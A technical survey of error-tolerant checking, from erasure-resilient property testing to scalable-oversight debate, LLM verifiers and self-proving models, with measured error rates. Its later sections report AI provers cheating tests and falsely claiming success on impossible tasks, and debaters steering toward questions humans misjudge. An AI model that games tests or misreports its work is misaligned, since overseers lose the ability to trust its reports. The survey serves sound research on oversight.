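Tell also studies the opposite promise, never accepting an ε-far input. A tester that keeps this promise and accepts valid inputs with some positive probability must read more than ε·n positions, provided that some input is at least 2ε-far. A checker that tolerates errors, reads only a few entries and gets no help from the prover must therefore risk both accepting bad inputs and rejecting good ones. With the prover's help, the shift method of Arnon and colleagues removes the risk of rejecting an honest prover.

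### Gaps instead of errors

A prover can also help by marking the entries it doesn't know, which leaves the checker with a gap where there might have been an error. *Erasure-Resilient Property Testing* introduced testers for inputs in which at most a fraction α of the entries are missing. *Erasures versus errors in local decoding and property testing* (Raskhodnikova, Ron-Zewi and Varma, 2021) uses a version in which the tester must accept if some way of filling the gaps makes the input valid, and reject if every way leaves it ε-far from valid.

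Letting the prover leave entries blank can make it possible for the checker to reject at the first failure again. Suppose an honest prover knows 99% of the entries in the table of a linear function and leaves the others blank. The checker runs the linearity test, draws again whenever a test hits a blank, and rejects at the first failure. The honest prover always passes, because all the entries that the checker compares are right.

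Suppose a dishonest prover's table also has at most 1% gaps, but is at least 4% away from linear however one fills them. The bounds for the linearity test imply that at least 11% of the tests would fail on any completed table. At most 3% of the tests hit a gap, so at least 8% read only filled entries and fail, and 56 tests catch the prover with probability 99%. If the honest prover had guessed the missing 1% and got them all wrong, the checker would have had to count failures, and would have needed about 200 tests to reduce both kinds of error to about 1%.

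The checker can safely discard tests that hit a gap because the gaps are fixed in advance and limited in number. Without that limit, a dishonest prover could leave a gap wherever an entry would expose it.

The usual binary-search test for sorted arrays always reads the middle entry, so it fails if that entry is missing. *Erasure-Resilient Property Testing* instead picks the search's split points at random and draws again if a chosen entry is missing. This tester always accepts an array whose gaps can be filled to make it sorted. It makes about log n/(ε(1 − α)) queries, so when half of the entries are missing, it needs about twice as many as usual. Tell's lower bound doesn't apply, because any two visible entries in the wrong order prove that no way of filling the gaps makes the array sorted.

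For properties of strings and functions, gaps are never much harder to handle than errors. *Erasure-Resilient Sublinear-Time Graph Algorithms* (2020) explains that a tolerant tester can fill each gap it reads with an arbitrary value. If at most a fraction α of the input is missing and some way of filling the gaps makes it valid, then the arbitrarily filled input is α-close to valid, so a tester with ε1 = α accepts it. If every way of filling the gaps leaves the input far from valid, the tester rejects.

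Missing entries are sometimes much easier to handle than wrong ones. If an error-correcting code repeats each bit three times, for example, a decoder can recover the bit when any two copies are missing, but not when two are wrong. For the Hadamard code, Raskhodnikova and colleagues studied list decoding, in which the decoder produces a short list of possible messages. It works with any fraction of missing entries below 1, but only with a fraction of wrong entries below 1/2. Ignoring constant factors, the number of queries and the length of the list are both about 2 when 49% of the entries are missing, and about 10,000 when 49% are wrong.

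They used this difference to modify the construction of Fischer and Fortnow. In the new property, a code protects the small part of the input that helps the tester. The code can recover enough of that part when some of its entries are missing, but not when the same fraction are wrong. A tester therefore needs only a constant number of queries to handle missing entries, but n^c queries, for some constant c > 0, to tolerate wrong ones.

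The advantage of gaps over errors is smaller when the decoder has to produce a single answer. Raskhodnikova and colleagues proved that if a decoder can recover any message bit with q queries to a table with gaps, another decoder for the same code can recover it with about 3^q queries to a table with errors. The fraction of errors the second decoder can handle is smaller than the fraction of gaps the first can handle, by a similar factor. For a small, fixed q, errors are therefore harder than gaps by at most a constant factor.

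Gaps can also make testing as hard as errors do. In Fischer and Fortnow's original construction, a prover who leaves the small proof section blank removes the tester's help as completely as one who fills it with zeros. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved that their near-linear lower bound also holds for gaps. Marking uncertain entries therefore helps most when the rest of the input contains enough information for the check. The prover must also know which entries it is unsure of, because any wrong guess it fills in is an ordinary error that the checker needs to tolerate.

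## Where honest errors fall, and what has been measured

A tolerance of 1% protects an honest prover only if it errs on at most 1% of the questions that come up during checking. The same applies to human experts in protocols that rely on their answers. Error rates depend heavily on the kind of question, so a rate measured on everyday questions can be a poor guide to the rate on questions in a debate.

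### An opponent who may rewrite some answers

Hilton and Irving proposed a way to cope with systematic human errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). Such errors recur on the same kind of question, so asking more people doesn't average them out. The proposal assumes that humans are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions, drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, Alice's opponent in the debate, gets an extra power with two rules:

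- Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions. If the debate puts a marked question to a human, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes.
- The marked questions may make up at most an ε-fraction of the questions drawn from μ.

With ε at 1%, Bob can change the answers to up to ten of 1,000 equally likely questions. If humans would wrongly side with Alice on eight of them, he can correct all eight. But he can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that still works whichever ten answers he makes wrong.

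When both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Hilton and Irving are less sure what happens with limited debaters, who can consider only the sets of questions they can describe efficiently.

A classifier covering every possible question would be far too large to write down, so the proposed solution is to save a snapshot of Bob, named Cliff, after Bob has seen the claim. The judge can ask Cliff whether he marks a given question, and rewinds him after each one, as Guan and colleagues do with their prover. To enforce the second rule, the judge draws questions from μ and counts how many Cliff marks. If ε is 1%, he should mark about ten or fewer in 1,000.

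The difficulty is that Cliff has to work out before the debate which answers he will want to replace. Constructing Cliff step by step during the debate might help, but different branches can lead to the same question, so there is no simple way to divide Bob's allowance among the branches.

### Steering towards questions that people misjudge

The proposal depends on the choice of μ, which could be the natural distribution (the questions people normally receive) or the induced distribution (the questions trained debaters end up asking people). Hilton and Irving warn that these can be very different.

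Suppose a lawyer misjudges half of all questions about clauses with nested exceptions and gets everything else right. If 2% of ordinary questions are of this kind, the lawyer's error rate is 1%. The rate rises if debaters raise such questions more often:

| Share of debate questions about nested exceptions | Lawyer's error rate |
|---|---|
| 2%, as in ordinary work | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% |
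| 100% | 50% |

If no question is more than K times as common in debates as in ordinary use, the error rate in debates is at most K times the ordinary rate. In the last row K is 50, so an ordinary error rate of 1% can become 50% in debates. This can happen even if the debaters don't plan to deceive anyone, because training rewards Alice for winning, and she wins with false claims most often on questions that people misjudge.

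Neither choice of μ avoids the problem. With the induced distribution, Bob's allowance is a share of the questions that debates raise. If the lawyer gets 500 of 1,000 such questions wrong and ε is 1%, Bob can correct only ten. With the natural distribution, the assumption of 1% errors is true, but nested exceptions are so rare that Bob's allowance covers half of them, so he could also overturn many of Alice's correct arguments.

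The single-prover protocols leave less room for steering, because the circuit determines which questions the expert gets. But the questions also depend on the input, so a model that writes both the contract and the proof could fill the contract with nested exceptions. If the expert misjudged half of those exceptions, the circuit's robustness would not protect against the errors.

### Objections to the proposal

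One reader asked how an experiment could determine ε when the true answers are often unavailable. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes answer more accurately, which gives some information about ε if μ is known. For the induced distribution, researchers can collect the questions from the debates. If a careful team rechecked 1,000 of them and disagreed with the original answer on ten, the rate of disagreement would be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, with 95% confidence. Researchers would have to repeat the check as training changed the debaters' behaviour, and it would miss every error that the team shared with the original judges.

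The team's advantage may also shrink. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight protocols and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge that the models lacked. Evaluators lose this knowledge advantage as models become more capable, so error rates measured with today's models may be too low for later ones.

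A second reply suggested choosing ε by usefulness. Developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. This finds the largest number of errors that arguments can contain and still be useful, but it doesn't show how many errors people make. The reply conceded this option isn't great.

Another objection is that Bob can change the few answers that matter. The reader who raised it imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with the human replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program. If μ weights all programs equally, Bob can change every relevant answer and stay within his allowance, so Alice loses unless she can settle the question without the oracle.

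The objection assumes that Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the claim, as he does in the version with a snapshot. If he had to choose before, he would have to divide his allowance among all possible claims. Suppose there are 1,000 possible claims, and each depends on its own separate thousandth of the answers. With ε = 1%, Bob could ruin ten claims, but he would have to pick them before knowing which claim would come up. An all-knowing Bob could still correct every human error, because the errors don't depend on which claim comes up. A real Bob would have to know all the errors in advance, which is much harder than finding the ones that matter to one claim.

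### Answers that are wrong every time

Contradictions reveal some errors without an answer key. If a model classifies a clause as enforceable in one answer and unenforceable in another, one of the answers is wrong. If 4% of pairs of answers about the same clause contradict each other, at least 2% of the answers are wrong. But answers that are consistently wrong don't contradict each other, so this method gives only a lower bound on the honest error rate.

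*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) shows how far below the true rate that limit can be. Its experiment used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, answered each question eight times.

All eight answers agreed on 142 questions, and on 12 of those they were all wrong. The answers differed on the other 56 questions, so at least one answer to each was wrong. Comparing the answers therefore shows that at least 56 of the 1,584 were errors, or 3.5%, but it cannot reveal the 96 errors on the 12 questions where all eight gave the same wrong answer.

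Majority voting relies on the assumption that errors are independent, and these results are direct evidence against it. The majority answer was wrong on 17% of the questions, compared with 21% when the same model answered and checked itself in a single call. If each attempt had been wrong 21% of the time independently of the others, a majority of eight would have been wrong on at most about 4%. Voting helped much less because many errors recurred across attempts.

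The figures can't be used as a value for ε1, because the questions are deliberately hard and each stands alone, whereas an honest proof consists mostly of easier steps. The figures do show that a prover can't measure its own error rate by answering the same questions again.

### What a second model accepts

Sedoc and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether one language model can check another. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five sub-claims. The verifier, usually a weaker model, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the sub-claim that looks most suspicious, and the prover may change its answer in response. The result counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts and the prover never changed its answer.

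We can calculate from the published results how often the verifier accepted right and wrong answers in this sense. These rates are the practical counterparts of completeness and soundness error. The table includes results from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test with questions from many fields.

| Test | Prover | Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Itself, with at least one challenge | 67% | 48% |
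| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, with at least one challenge | 73% | 33% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 58% | 27% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 39% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 33% |

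No verifier came close to accepting every correct answer. The strictest one, GPT-5.4-mini, accepted only two of GPT-5.4's 44 wrong answers, but it rejected 71 of the 154 correct ones.

In the last row, the verifier accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. A checker that treated the verifier's acceptance as evidence for an answer would have done worse than one that ignored it.

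The first and third rows give some indication of how far errors coincide between models. When Sonnet challenged itself, it accepted 48% of its own wrong answers, while Haiku, a weaker model from the same company, accepted 33% of them. Haiku therefore caught some errors that Sonnet missed. A direct measurement would have both models answer the same questions separately. If each were wrong on 20% of them and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4%, and any excess over 4% would show how far the errors coincide.

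Comparing repeated answers and using a verifier caught partly different errors. Sonnet got 12 questions wrong all eight times, and Haiku did not accept the answer on eight of them. Haiku accepted 13 wrong answers, but Sonnet's eight answers had disagreed on nine of those questions. Of the 107 answers that passed both checks, four were wrong.

More rounds of questioning don't necessarily help, because a verifier that doesn't know the subject will miss the same flaw in every round. In earlier theoretical work, Zhang and Sedoc assumed that the rounds are independent, which makes a false claim very unlikely to survive many of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the assumptions of an ideal verifier and independent rounds, and bounds the two kinds of failure separately.

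All the experiment's provers defended what they took to be the best answer. A prover that tried to deceive might get many more wrong answers accepted, so the last column doesn't give a soundness guarantee. The experiment also graded only the final answers, and a right answer can rest on a wrong sub-claim. The results therefore don't measure what fraction of the sub-claims were wrong, a figure that a tolerant checker needs.

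### Guessing instead of leaving a gap

A checker can handle gaps more easily than errors, but only if the prover leaves gaps where it would otherwise make errors. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how well models do this with factual questions that they may decline to answer, from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version of the test has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

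Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed the lowest rates in October 2026 as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. When Astra didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

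This is not the honest error rate, because it leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. To get the share of all questions that a model got wrong, one can use the firm's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. If a is the share of right answers and w the share of wrong ones, then

a − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11(1 − a),

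which gives a of about 59% and w of about 5%. The other 37% or so were refusals and partial answers.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the list, but its net score was 46, so it must have got 22% wrong. That is almost five times as many errors as Carbon made, so Carbon might be the better prover for a checker that can skip gaps. Carbon's 5% error rate is still well above the 1% tolerance in many of the earlier examples, and the checker would also have to cope with gaps in more than a third of the entries.

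The choice of questions affects these numbers. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Its results are useful for comparing how willing models are to guess on difficult facts, but they can't determine ε1 for a proof whose steps are mostly routine.

### Models that prove their own answers

Some experiments avoid human judgment by having a model prove its answer to a fixed program, the verifier. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model β-self-proving if, on an input drawn from a given distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it with probability at least β. The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover, while the trained model's completeness holds only on average over inputs.

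Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of integers that give the answer when each is multiplied by one of the inputs and the results are added. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and a proof is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both inputs. The equation implies that any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger. A wrong answer therefore has no valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

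The first training method had the model imitate valid proofs. A second stage rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted. A separate method also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the two integers, in the examples. Amit and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof | Share of correct answers left unproved |
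|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| Imitating proofs, then rewards | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The first model was almost always right, yet the verifier would have rejected 39% of its correct answers. A tolerant verifier wouldn't help, since a pair that is slightly off proves nothing. For example, replacing 3 with 4 changes the sum above from 6 to 36. The improvement came from training the model to make fewer errors in its proofs. After a rejection, the user can also safely ask for a new proof any number of times, because the soundness error is zero.

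Whether another attempt helps depends on how the failures are distributed. An average success rate of 96% could mean that the model fails 4% of the time on every pair of numbers, so a second attempt nearly always works, or that it always fails on 4% of the pairs. In the second case, someone who chose only those pairs would reduce its success rate to zero, just as debaters can raise a lawyer's error rate from 1% to 50%. But no choice of inputs can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, because soundness holds for every input.

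The failures also depended on the base in which the numbers were written, which is unrelated to the mathematics. Amit and colleagues trained models in 68 different bases, and the models proved a few percentage points more of their answers when the base had more distinct prime factors. So a trained model's honest errors can follow a pattern, even on a task as uniform as this one.

### Errors that reviewers miss

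Training can also change which errors remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers AI systems that do AI safety research, where human reviewers often can't tell whether a conclusion is right. Training on the reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch.

Training away the errors that reviewers find can make them underestimate how many remain. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch each obvious error with probability 90% and each subtle one with probability 10%. They find about 45 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones. If training removes exactly those, about 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, and the next review finds only about 9. The number found falls by more than 80%, although the true number only halves. If the reviewers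 assumed that they still caught half of all errors, they would estimate that 18 remained instead of 50. A checker that set ε1 from this estimate would reject honest proofs.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that differ from human ones and that reviewers may not think to look for. One of their examples is a research agent that names a file in a way that lets the model under test tell it is being tested.

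They also argue, without measuring it, that models with the same weights and training data are likely to make errors that coincide. If ten papers each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten relied on the same assumption, and it had a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten were wrong would be at least 5%.

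Shared causes of error matter for a tolerant checker because its threshold applies to each proof separately. Consider honest proofs with a million entries and an average error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, nearly every proof has between 9,700 and 10,300 of them, and a tolerance of 1.1% is enough. But the same average could come from proofs of which 98% have no errors and 2% have half their entries wrong. The checker would then need a tolerance of 50% to accept the bad proofs, and a smaller increase would make no difference. To choose ε1, the designer therefore has to know how the error rate varies from proof to proof as well as its average.

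Some measured behaviour isn't honest error. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from spring 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A prover that behaves like this on steps it can't carry out will submit the most wrong entries where the proof is hardest.

The argument is weaker where a test can measure the errors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI researchers reduced ten known kinds of misbehaviour in models, as measured by public benchmarks and automated audits. It cautions that the result may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, which is the kind that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. They propose studying such research through tasks that experts can grade but non-experts find hard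 to judge, and through finished research projects too recent for the model to know. In both cases, researchers could compare the reviewers' verdicts with known answers and count the errors the reviewers missed.
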